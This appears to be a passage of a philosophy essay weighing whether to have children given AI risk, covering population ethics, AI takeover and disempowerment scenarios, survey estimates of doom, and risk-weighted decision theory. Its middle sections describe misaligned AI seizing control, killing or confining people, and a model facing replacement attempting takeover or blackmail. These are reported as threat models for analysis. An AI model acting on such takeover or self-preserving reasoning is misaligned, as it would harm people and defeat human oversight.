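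Greedy neutrality can cancel out good things as well as bad ones, so if a defender says that having children helps other people, that benefit may no longer make the outcome better. Frick tries to avoid these results by saying that which of two outcomes is better can depend on what other choices were available. Mogensen objects that the outcomes might come about without anyone choosing them.

### A child who could not have lived in a better world

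Parents whose child grows up in terrible conditions might say that she could not have had a better start, because in a better world she would never have existed. They would probably be right about the facts. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. AI already affects where people work and whom they meet, and a child conceived some years from now would almost certainly not exist in a world that had stopped developing AI.

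This is the non-identity problem, and it applies to public decisions too. Pummer describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now but would greatly improve life for trillions of people two centuries later. But the policy would change which people are born, so if governments rejected it, the people born later could not say the rejection had made them worse off.

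A child whose life is below the zero level can still complain that it is bad for her. The problem is harder when a child's life is disappointing but above zero. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who would have twelve good years and forty mildly bad ones for a total of +4, or wait five years and have a different child with a total of +80. Most people think the couple has a strong reason to wait. But the first child would have no complaint, since her life is good on balance and she could not have had the other child's life.

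Narveson tried to deal with such cases by adding a rule that parents who are going to have a child should have the happier one. McMahan objected that parents who break the rule make nobody worse off, so Narveson's own principles can't support it. Frick claims that his conditional reasons do better than this rule. On his view, a couple have no reason to create someone just because she would be happy, but if they are going to create someone, they have a reason to choose the child whose life will go better. If he is right, a couple who think conditions may soon improve can have a reason to wait without having a reason to become parents.

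### The total view

Supporters of the total view reject the claim about happiness. They judge an outcome by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. If nobody else is affected, creating a child changes that total by the amount of welfare in her life. The happier her life would be, the stronger the reason to create her, and misery counts against creating her as much as an equal amount of happiness counts in favor.

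This avoids the difficulties about complaints and neutral lives, and it easily explains why a couple should wait for the child at +80. But it implies that people who choose to stay childless when they could have happy children are acting against a moral reason, often a strong one. Parfit showed that it also leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

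Some philosophers try to avoid this with critical-level theories, in which a new life improves the world only if its welfare *w* is above some positive level *c*. Creating the child then changes the total by *w* − *c*. The table uses an invented critical level of 20.

| The child's life | Lifetime welfare | Procreation asymmetry | Total view | Critical level of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand years in utopia | +1,000 | No reason to create | +1,000 | +980 |
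| Happy, ending at twelve | +12 | No reason either way | +12 | −8 |
| Twelve good years, then forty bad ones | −28 | Strong reason against | −28 | −48 |

On the total view, the short happy life is a modest reason to have the child, and the life that ends in misery is a reason not to. So a parent can think that happiness and misery count equally and still regard survival in terrible conditions as worse for the child than quick extinction. On the critical-level theory, twelve happy years are slightly worse than no life, because they don't contain enough good to reach the required level. But the life that ends in misery still ranks last, because subtracting the same amount from every life can't change their order.

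The total view and the asymmetry differ most over utopia. Someone who accepts the total view can weigh the happiness of a possible utopian life against the misery of a possible terrible one, and may conclude that having a child is well worth the risk. The strict form of the asymmetry rules out this weighing for the child's sake, however long and happy the utopian life would be.

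## How likely each outcome is thought to be

Whatever a couple believe about happiness and misery, survival in terrible conditions is a strong reason against having a child only if it has a real chance of happening. People who write about AI have thought much harder about how it might kill everyone than about how it might leave people alive and miserable. They have published many estimates of the probability of "doom", by which some mean extinction and others mean the loss of human control. Estimates for miserable survival are much scarcer, so anyone judging its likelihood has to start with the ways it could happen.

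### Why an AI might kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work together at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known case for extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, they argue as follows:

1. AI companies don't write a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves as they like, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
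2. Goals that arise this way will probably differ from the ones the company wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. An AI far more capable than people could pursue its goals whether or not they objected.
4. For almost any goal, keeping people alive is not the best use of the land, energy and materials they need.

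On this account, people die because the AI puts their surroundings to other uses or because they might build a rival to it, not because it hates them. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, puts the second reason this way: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

Many AI researchers doubt the second step. When leading figures in AI safety met in February 2026, some thought researchers could solve alignment and had already reduced much of the worrying behavior in recent models. Others thought the same models had flaws that would be disastrous in a more capable system. If the optimists are right, there may be no takeover.

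A person can also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because an AI might take control of the world without killing everyone. This objection matters to a prospective parent because it lowers the chance of extinction but raises the chance of living under an AI that nobody chose or can remove.

### Why it might leave people alive

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives the fullest version of that objection. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He agrees that an AI with complete power and no motive to spare people would end up killing them, probably as a side effect of a huge industrial expansion. But he thinks that sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it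 could eventually control. An AI that cared about people only a little might therefore spare them. It might also do so because it expected to deal one day with other powerful beings, such as aliens, who would reward it for this. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI in control would have at least a small motive of this kind.

He concludes that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of ending in human extinction. He attributes about 15 percentage points of this to industrial expansion and 5 to the takeover itself, since killing people might make it easier for an AI to win. Another 4 come from the possibility that AIs actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share who die is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half.

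One reader thought Greenblatt had confused caring a little about something with spending a little on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth might still prefer whatever it could make from one more galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices when the need arises, as people often do, and that even people who want to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The two disagree about how an AI's motives would be structured, and no one can yet observe the motives of a system that powerful.

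Another commenter expected a takeover to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill no one, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have the exact force needed to kill half the passengers. The commenter thought only a narrow range of abilities and aims would lead an AI to kill half of humanity, and estimated that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average.

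Greenblatt's estimates don't directly give a parent the risks to a child born now. His 25 percent includes any extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so the child might grow old and die before some of those extinctions. He also counts people as dead if they are changed without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, or worse, so his figure for deaths includes some people who would still be alive in terrible conditions.

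Survival after a takeover might not resemble ordinary life. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running them as software might use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has, and preserving the Earth would use the most. So an AI that cared very little about people might keep them alive while taking away almost everything around them.

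An AI might also have a use for people. Greenblatt mentions that it might want human allies during a takeover, but that reason would no longer apply once it was secure. A LessWrong member suggested that it might keep some people to study them. Nobody can rule this out, but it is hard to see why such a capable system would need more than a few people, or need them for long.

### Losing influence little by little

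*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. People now influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because neither can run without them. Pay for labor accounts for about 60 percent of US national output, and consumer spending for about 70 percent. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide.

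Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people may be at least as rich as they are now, perhaps because the state pays them an income, while AI systems direct a growing share of economic activity. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. People would then be surviving in terrible conditions that nobody intended, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

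They also explain why such conditions might last. Past governments have seized property, taken away rights and committed genocide, but all of them relied on people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A state that relied on machines instead could neglect those needs without collapsing for that reason.

The best objection is that people would still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to stop a process that was about to sideline them. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and if researchers had solved alignment, honest AI advisers could warn them in time. The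 notes estimate that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it is much less reassuring for an ordinary family. Even according to the notes, only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on. A child whose parents had only their wages might be in much the same position whether AI systems or a few thousand shareholders ran the economy, because her welfare would depend on whether those in control chose to share.

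In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse, as if people wouldn't organize to stop their society's decline. He is probably right that a slow, unopposed decline is unlikely. But he also thinks that fear of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists. Resistance might therefore save a child from poverty under machines but still expose her to years of upheaval.

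### Rule by a few people

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. At present even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and some coups have failed because enough of them refused. A ruler with AI systems that could fight, plan and administer would not need their cooperation.

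One reader of the coup report objected that anyone who attempted a coup this way would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, without other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. So some attempts at tyranny would end in an AI takeover, and the child's prospects would then depend on whether the AI spares people.

A more important objection for a parent is that absolute power need not make people miserable. The ruler of a fully automated economy could make everyone comfortable at almost no cost, and would not need forced labor or terror to stay in power. But rulers have also persecuted people out of hatred or ideology, and automation would not remove those motives. The persecuted group might have no prospect of being rescued by a mutiny or a revolution.

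*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that the centralization of power had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. However, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so the figure is very weak evidence about the chance that a child will grow up under a lasting tyranny. A LessWrong member estimated something closer to that, putting the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at around 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a direct takeover by AI. That is one person's guess, and many people living through the loss of democracy would still have good lives.

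### Threats between AI systems

If several powerful AI systems came into conflict, people could suffer because they lived where the fighting was, or because one system threatened to hurt them to win concessions from another. The system making the threat would not need to care about people, as long as its opponent did. This is one of the few ways extreme suffering could be inflicted deliberately without a cruel AI or ruler.

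Greenblatt mentions threats as a way people could end up worse off than dead, but he finds it unclear why any powerful being would single out a group as powerless as humans would be by then. Threats are also wasteful, because whoever makes one gains only if the other side gives in, and loses time and resources if they have to carry it out. Two very capable systems might find a bargain that suited both, or might make a policy of never giving in, which would leave no reason to threaten them. Human governments know this and still sometimes carry out threats, because they misjudge each other or want their future threats to be believed. AI systems might make fewer such mistakes, but nobody knows how to measure how many fewer.

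A more immediate version involves threats against people themselves. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, one respondent noted that companies replace their AI models after a short time, so a model about to be replaced might attempt a takeover even with poor odds, and might blackmail humanity with threats of violence. The respondent added that a failed attempt could serve as a warning. In that case, the harm might be brief and people might become more careful.

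### An AI that is almost right

An AI that almost shares human values has more reason to keep people alive than an indifferent one. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discussed how misjudged values could lead to suffering in "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (2017), and people who study these risks, known as s-risks, often call the worst cases near misses. Suppose a company trains an AI to protect people, and the AI learns to value their safety and long lives but not their freedom or companionship. It might keep everyone alive, isolated and unable to leave, for as long as it could. A child could live this way for far longer than an ordinary lifetime.

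If alignment research improves from hopeless to nearly good enough, extinction may become less likely while a near miss that leads to misery becomes more likely. Only further improvement would reduce both risks. This doesn't mean researchers should stop, since better alignment also makes the good outcomes more likely.

The main reason to doubt that AI would keep people alive in misery is that this requires a narrow range of alignment, in which the AI cares enough about people to keep them alive but not enough to notice or mind that they hate their lives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that this middle level of alignment may be unstable. Companies will put huge numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. Systems that are already fairly well aligned would help people correct the remaining errors, while badly misaligned ones would make little progress or sabotage the work. Most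 cases would then end up either close to what people want or far from it. But this depends on people finding the errors while they can still correct them. An AI that was already in control, and confident that it was protecting everyone, might resist being changed.

### What the published numbers measure

The estimate most people heard in September 2026 was Hubinger's, which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes as ">10% within the next decade". According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened his decade to about four years, and its summary put the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at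 almost 90 percent.

Other well-known estimates are for different events. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, as Axios reports, though he told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, who says 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

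Surveys at least put the same question to many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In a 2022 tournament, whose results were published the next year, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In the much smaller *Quick polls*, twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life, and five to seven estimated the chance of disempowerment. Organizers of the February 2026 meeting on AI safety also surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers.

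| Who answered | What they estimated | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forum readers, December 2025 | Mass loss of life, if people build AI as capable as humans | 15% |
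| Forum readers in the same poll (seven at most) | Disempowerment without mass loss of life, on the same condition | 15% |
| People at the AI safety meeting, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

These groups disagree partly because of who is in them. People who think AI poses little danger rarely attend meetings about preventing extinction, and one critic of the 2026 survey said the organizers had invited people who already shared much of their outlook. The superforecasters had no such reason to be pessimistic, but the institute later found that they had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at advanced mathematics, and their figure is now four years old. Opinions also vary widely within each group. The tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, after excluding the few answers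 of zero and then the most extreme 5 percent at each end.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem for a parent. Two researchers could both have answered 10 percent to the question in the 2023 survey, even if one thought AI might kill everyone and the other thought it might leave people comfortable but powerless. At the 2026 meeting, one person put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Of the 21 forum readers who said what they would count as doom, about 80 percent did not include disempowerment.

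Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among specialists, several times their figures for extinction. Both groups therefore thought that an AI disaster on this scale would probably leave survivors. They didn't estimate what the survivors' lives would be like.

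None of these surveys asked for the chance that people survive in misery. The *Quick polls* included a "suffering catastrophe" in a list of possible futures, but asked only which futures people would call doom. The closest we can get is to combine estimates made for other purposes. One AI safety researcher, in a comment on the 2026 survey, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, their figures suggest roughly:

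- a 9 percent chance of human extinction (0.35 × 0.25), though perhaps long after the takeover
- a 17 or 18 percent chance that any particular person alive at the time dies as a result (0.35 × 0.5)
- an equal chance that she lives on under the AI

The last figure is larger than many people's estimates of extinction, and it covers everything from comfort to torment. A parent most needs to know how it divides between them, but neither writer offers a number. Greenblatt comes closest. He gives an 8 percent chance that, if AI takes over, many people die because an AI actively wants to kill them or do something equivalent to them. Multiplying that by the 35 percent chance of takeover gives about 3 percent. Most of that is presumably killing, and he adds that fates worse than death are also possible outside his category of deaths. The 3 percent is therefore neither an estimate of the chance of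 a terrible life nor an upper limit on it.

### Whether extreme suffering is as likely as extinction

Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. In a talk the same year, Max Daniel, then at the organization now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Sotala later said in an interview that some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, although this depended on many assumptions. None of these statements includes a percentage.

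The LessWrong reader who feared that a child might suffer unimaginably relied on sources like these. The reader who found that fear surprising was thinking only of people now alive. A third person noticed that the examples in Sotala's interview tended to involve other kinds of suffering, such as suffering inside computer processes that an AI would run for its own purposes. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the risk to people now alive from the risk of these other kinds of suffering.

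Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction and s-risks each have a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that in nine out of ten s-risk futures, the victims are all animals or digital minds, and the people alive now have either died or live tolerably well. That leaves a 1 percent chance that present-day people are among the victims. If half of present-day people are victims in those futures, a particular child has a 0.5 percent chance of a life of extreme suffering. S-risks can therefore be as likely as extinction while extreme suffering remains very unlikely for anyone now living, so it would be a mistake to apply the 10 percent figure to a child.

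The second person's 0.5 percent also covers only part of the risk of a terrible life, because it leaves out disasters too small to count as s-risks. Someone who thought torment almost impossible might still see a 5 percent chance of a regime harsh enough to make many lives worse than no life at all.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Even people who agreed on what an s-risk is would still disagree about the odds, because some expect near misses to be common and others expect them to be rare. Those who think extreme suffering very unlikely can point out that an AI or a ruler would have to gain complete control, keep people alive, and treat them terribly for years. Those who fear it can reply that keeping people alive takes few resources and that such suffering could come about in several separate ways. The number of ways matters less than it seems to if each is improbable,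 and nobody has shown that any of them is likely.

For people now alive, torment may be less likely than extinction. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about AI's goals, an AI's indifference to people is enough to kill everyone, while lasting torment usually requires someone or something to take an interest in them. Oppression and severe poverty don't require that interest. Governments and economies have produced both many times without AI, and the proposed ways AI could cause them don't depend on a sudden takeover. For a child born now, oppression or severe poverty may therefore be at least as likely as extinction, although the surveys can't settle this.

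## How a small chance of a terrible life can be weighed

A couple who settle on a rough figure for the chance of a terrible life still have to decide how much weight to give it. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get the expected value of the choice. Nobody has the numbers this requires, but trying the method with invented ones shows which assumptions a decision depends on.

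### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good life has lifetime welfare of +80, a happy life that ends at ten has +10, and a long terrible life has −800. The last figure would fit a child who had ten good years at +1 each and then 81 years at −10 each. Suppose also that the chances of these lives are 85 percent, 14 percent and 1 percent. The expected value for the child is:

(0.85 × 80) + (0.14 × 10) + (0.01 × −800) = 68 + 1.4 − 8 = 61.4

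The chance of a terrible life lowers the total by 8 but leaves it far above the zero level. Someone who accepted these numbers and this method would think the child had good prospects.

Moving a percentage point of probability from the good life to the terrible one lowers the total more than twelve times as much as moving it to the early death. If the couple grow more worried about quick extinction and move ten points from the good life to the early death, the total falls by 0.10 × (80 − 10) = 7. If they instead move one point from the good life to the terrible one, it falls by 0.01 × (80 + 800) = 8.8.

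The total would fall to zero only if the terrible life were much worse or much more likely. The good life and the early death together contribute 69.4, so a 1 percent chance of a terrible life cancels them only if that life scores −6,940. Each of its 81 bad years would have to be about 86 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. If the terrible life stays at −800, its probability has to rise to about 8 percent, with the probability of the good life falling by the same amount.

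The table gives the expected value for other combinations, with the chance of an early death held at 14 percent.

| Chance of a terrible life | If it scores −80 | If it scores −800 | If it scores −8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +70.0 | +69.3 | +62.1 |
| 1% | +68.6 | +61.4 | −10.6 |
| 5% | +62.2 | +26.2 | −333.8 |

If one person puts the chance of a terrible life at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, they can still reach the same decision, unless they think such a life would be extraordinarily bad.

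These totals assume that a good life is by far the most likely outcome. Someone almost sure of quick extinction might instead give the child a 99 percent chance of dying happy at ten and a 1 percent chance of the life at −800, for a total of 9.9 − 8 = 1.9. The total drops below zero once the chance of the terrible life passes about 1.2 percent, because ten happy years offset less risk than eighty do. So the people most convinced that AI will soon kill everyone have the most reason not to ignore the chance that it will leave people alive in terrible conditions.

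### Counting misery for more

Giving suffering extra weight can change the answer. If the couple multiply the terrible life's −800 by ten, the expected value falls from 61.4 to −10.6. Any multiplier above about 8.7 brings it below zero.

That multiplier applies only to the terrible life. As with the twelve-year childhood discussed earlier, counting all suffering tenfold would rule out many ordinary happy lives, even in a world without AI.

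On the strict form of the procreation asymmetry, the good life and the early death both count for nothing, so only the −8 is left. If the chance of the terrible life were one in a million, the result would be −0.0008, which is still below zero. As far as the child's sake is concerned, any chance of misery therefore decides against having the child, however good the child's life might otherwise be. The parents' own reasons for wanting a child could still outweigh so small a number.

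In a milder version of the asymmetry, happiness can cancel misery but is not a reason to create anyone. The expected happiness of 69.4 then cancels the expected misery of 8, so the child's welfare gives the couple no reason for or against having the child. This seems closer to what most people who accept the asymmetry believe, since they don't usually object to a birth because of a one-in-a-million risk of a terrible life.

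### Lives that technology could prolong

The calculation changes if advanced technology could extend any life to, say, 10,000 years. A 1 percent chance of living that long at −10 a year would lower the expected value by 1,000. A happy life of the same length at +1 a year would be worth 10,000, so it would need a 10 percent chance to make up for this. Ordinary lives and early deaths can't change the total by more than 80, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the two very long lives, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

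The method would fail if the years had no limit. An infinite gain and an infinite loss have no definite sum, even if one is much more likely than the other. If only misery could be endless, any chance of it, however small, would outweigh everything else.

Religious parents have faced a version of this problem for centuries. In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, the philosopher Chad Vance notes that many Christians and Muslims think any given child may well go to hell and suffer infinitely. He cites Kenneth Himma, who argued in 2016 that this belief alone makes it wrong for Christians to have children. Believers may reply that a child also has a chance of heaven, or that people choose hell. The second reply would not help with AI, since nobody would choose to live in terrible conditions under it.

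No human life could last forever if the universe eventually stops supporting life, so the numbers are enormous rather than infinite. One way to keep them from dominating the expected value is to cap how much a life's length can raise or lower its value. If no life could score below −10,000, a 1 percent chance of misery could lower the expected value by at most 100. But a cap implies that, once a life has reached it, another thousand years of misery make the life no worse for the person living it, which is hard to believe.

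### Arguments against taking the risk at all

Risk-based antinatalism is the view that having children is wrong, or doubtful, because it exposes them to a chance of a very bad life. Magnusson (2022) observes in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* that someone can argue this way without sharing Benatar's assumptions that every life is bad and that existing is always worse than never existing. A person may think most lives are very good and still hold that parents have no right to gamble with someone else's life.

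The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry gave an early version of the argument in 2004. He imagined a sealed box that probably holds jewels but may hold explosives. Its owner can keep it shut or give it to a stranger, who will have to open it. Häyry applied a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Since any life could turn out terribly, the rule favors never having children.

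Häyry has since allowed that this may be too strict. In *Children into this world?*, a short summary of his later work, he reports colleagues' objection that his argument relied on a "ridiculously timid" attitude to risk, and that nobody could do anything while trying to avoid every possible disaster. He now concludes that people should not have children if they base their choice on the child's quality of life and believe it would be unacceptably low. That is much easier to accept, but it gives little guidance to a couple who expect their child to have a good life and fear a 1 percent chance of a terrible one.

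Vance does not rely on such extreme caution. He asks readers to imagine a world where everyone drops dead at forty. An amateur scientist called Barry discovers an engineered virus that would give people another eighty years on average. He knows it would also give a quarter of them something horrific, such as a disabling disease or constant pain, but he releases it without asking anyone. Vance thinks this is wrong even if most of the injured still gain overall, and he thinks parents do much the same when they have a child.

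Vance bases his figure of 25 percent on American statistics on disease, disabling pain, violence, abuse and early death. The chances of each add up to 81.2 percent, which he reduces to at least 25 percent because many people suffer more than one of these harms. About a quarter of the 81.2 points are harms that the child would do to others, which he counts because he thinks parents should not help to create future victims. He also counts death before the age of five, which treats a short life as a harm in itself. Someone who thinks a short happy life is worth starting would dispute this.

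Following Benatar, Vance distinguishes a life worth living, in the sense of worth continuing, from a life "worth initiating". He accepts that most people who suffer these harms have lives worth living. But he thinks parents owe a child a very high chance of a life above some minimum standard, and that a one in four chance of something horrific is too high.

Vance's statistics record what happens to people rather than how their lives go as a whole. A woman whose partner once hit her, or who develops multiple sclerosis at fifty, may have a long life that she and everyone who knows her consider good. Vance needs to show that her parents should not have created her. The frequency of violence or disease doesn't show this, because severe harm is much more common than a life below the zero level.

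Other philosophers put the objection in terms of rights or consent. Hereth and Ferrucci (2021) argue in *Here's not looking at you, kid* that having a child will violate the child's right to physical security once the child exists. Some of Vance's opponents say that parents may presume a child's consent, since most people are glad to be alive. Following Shiffrin, Vance replies that consent is easiest to presume when a harm is minor, temporary and necessary to prevent a greater one, and when the person's own attitude to risk can guide the decision. None of this holds for severe harms that come with being born. Magnusson (2026) notes in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that several philosophers have recently answered the argument from consent, some by rejecting the principle behind it.

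Vance also has an argument for readers who remain unsure. He imagines a junkyard worker who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a child has climbed into the next car due for crushing. The worker should leave the car alone. More generally, Vance says people should refrain from an act when they can't tell whether it is permissible but know that refraining is. This principle may work for the car, because the worker loses almost nothing by waiting. It is less convincing for a couple who would give up something central to their lives by remaining childless, and supporters of the total view would add that not creating a happy child is itself a moral loss.

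### Which risks parents may impose

Rivka Weinberg, a philosopher at Scripps College in California, agrees that parents impose the risks of life on their children but thinks they are often entitled to. One of the two tests in her book *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015) is about motive. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks what justifies having a child is the desire to take on a parent's responsibility for another person.

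The other test, which she calls Procreative Balance and which Public Discourse quotes in full, is about risk. Parents are to imagine that they are about to be born with the same risks their child would face, and that in return for accepting those risks they would be allowed to have children who face them too. They may have the child if accepting this bargain would not be irrational. The test assumes that the parents will exist whatever they answer, so they can't defend a dreadful prospect by saying that it is better than not existing.

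Weinberg draws here on John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Under her test, a parent considers the decision both as the person who wants a child and as the child who bears the risk. The test also allows for disagreement. Quartz's *When is it immoral to have children*, an interview with her, mentions that reasonable people differ about which risks are reasonable. In the invented example, someone who badly wanted children could probably accept a 1 percent chance of a terrible life without being irrational, and someone else could refuse it without being irrational. Accepting a 30 percent chance would be much harder to defend.

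Expecting quick extinction creates a problem for this test that ordinary risks do not. The bargain is fair because the child will also be free to have children one day. A child who dies at ten never gets that freedom, and neither would many people living in terrible conditions. This matters little when 85 percent of children can expect a full life. But if everyone is almost certain to die within fifteen years, hardly any child born now would get that freedom in exchange for the risk. The parents would then have to justify the risk by the child's happy years alone.

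### Caution about bad outcomes

A more moderate kind of caution falls between maximin and expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed it in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as risk-weighted expected utility, where "utility" means the value of an outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher who values every new species equally. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems rational to prefer the certain 49.

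To apply Buchak's theory to the child, start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement. The child will score at least −800. There is a 99 percent chance of doing at least 810 better than that, and an 85 percent chance of doing a further 70 better. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement by its probability:

−800 + (0.99 × 810) + (0.85 × 70) = 61.4

A cautious person first shrinks the probabilities with a risk function, written *r*. If *r* squares each probability, 0.99 becomes 0.9801 and 0.85 becomes 0.7225:

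−800 + (0.9801 × 810) + (0.7225 × 70) = 44.5

How much caution is reasonable is a matter of judgment. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that people may reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit. In her theory, such a person treats a one in two chance of doing better as if it were one in six, which is the effect of raising each probability to the power of about 2.6. The table shows the weight each of the three lives then receives.

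| | Ordinary expected value | Probabilities squared | Close to Buchak's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good life (+80) | 85% | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Happy life ending at ten (+10) | 14% | 25.8% | 31.7% |
| Terrible life (−800) | 1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Total for the child | +61.4 | +44.5 | +35.2 |

Even someone near the limit of reasonable caution would therefore reach a positive total here. With this risk function, the total would fall to zero only if a terrible life scored about −2,170, compared with −6,940 for someone who took the expected value. Other risk functions that agree with Buchak's figure could give the worst 1 percent of outcomes more weight than this one.

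Caution makes far more difference when a couple are relying on an unlikely good outcome. Suppose they see a 1 percent chance of utopia and a 1 percent chance of equally intense misery, with ordinary life in between. Squaring the probabilities gives utopia a weight of 0.0001 and misery a weight of 0.0199, about 200 times as much. A cautious parent will therefore rarely think a small chance of utopia makes up for an equal chance of misery.

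### From one child to all of humanity

Pettigrew used this effect to challenge longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be one of our highest priorities and therefore want to prevent human extinction. He imagined a future in which 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, and another in which the same number live lives as bad as the first are good. He gave the happy future a one in 100,000 chance, a hundred times the one in 10 million chance he gave the miserable one. By ordinary expected value, reducing the risk of extinction is clearly worthwhile.

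Pettigrew then modelled moderate caution by raising the probabilities to the power of 1.5. This gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one, although it is still a hundred times less likely. An imaginary charity that worked for a peaceful, painless end to humanity would then rank above one that tried to prevent extinction. Pettigrew did not endorse this conclusion. He expected many people to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' assumptions, but he remained undecided.

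The result does not apply to most couples, because Pettigrew assumed that the best future was extremely unlikely. In the invented example, a good life has an 85 percent chance and keeps most of its weight.

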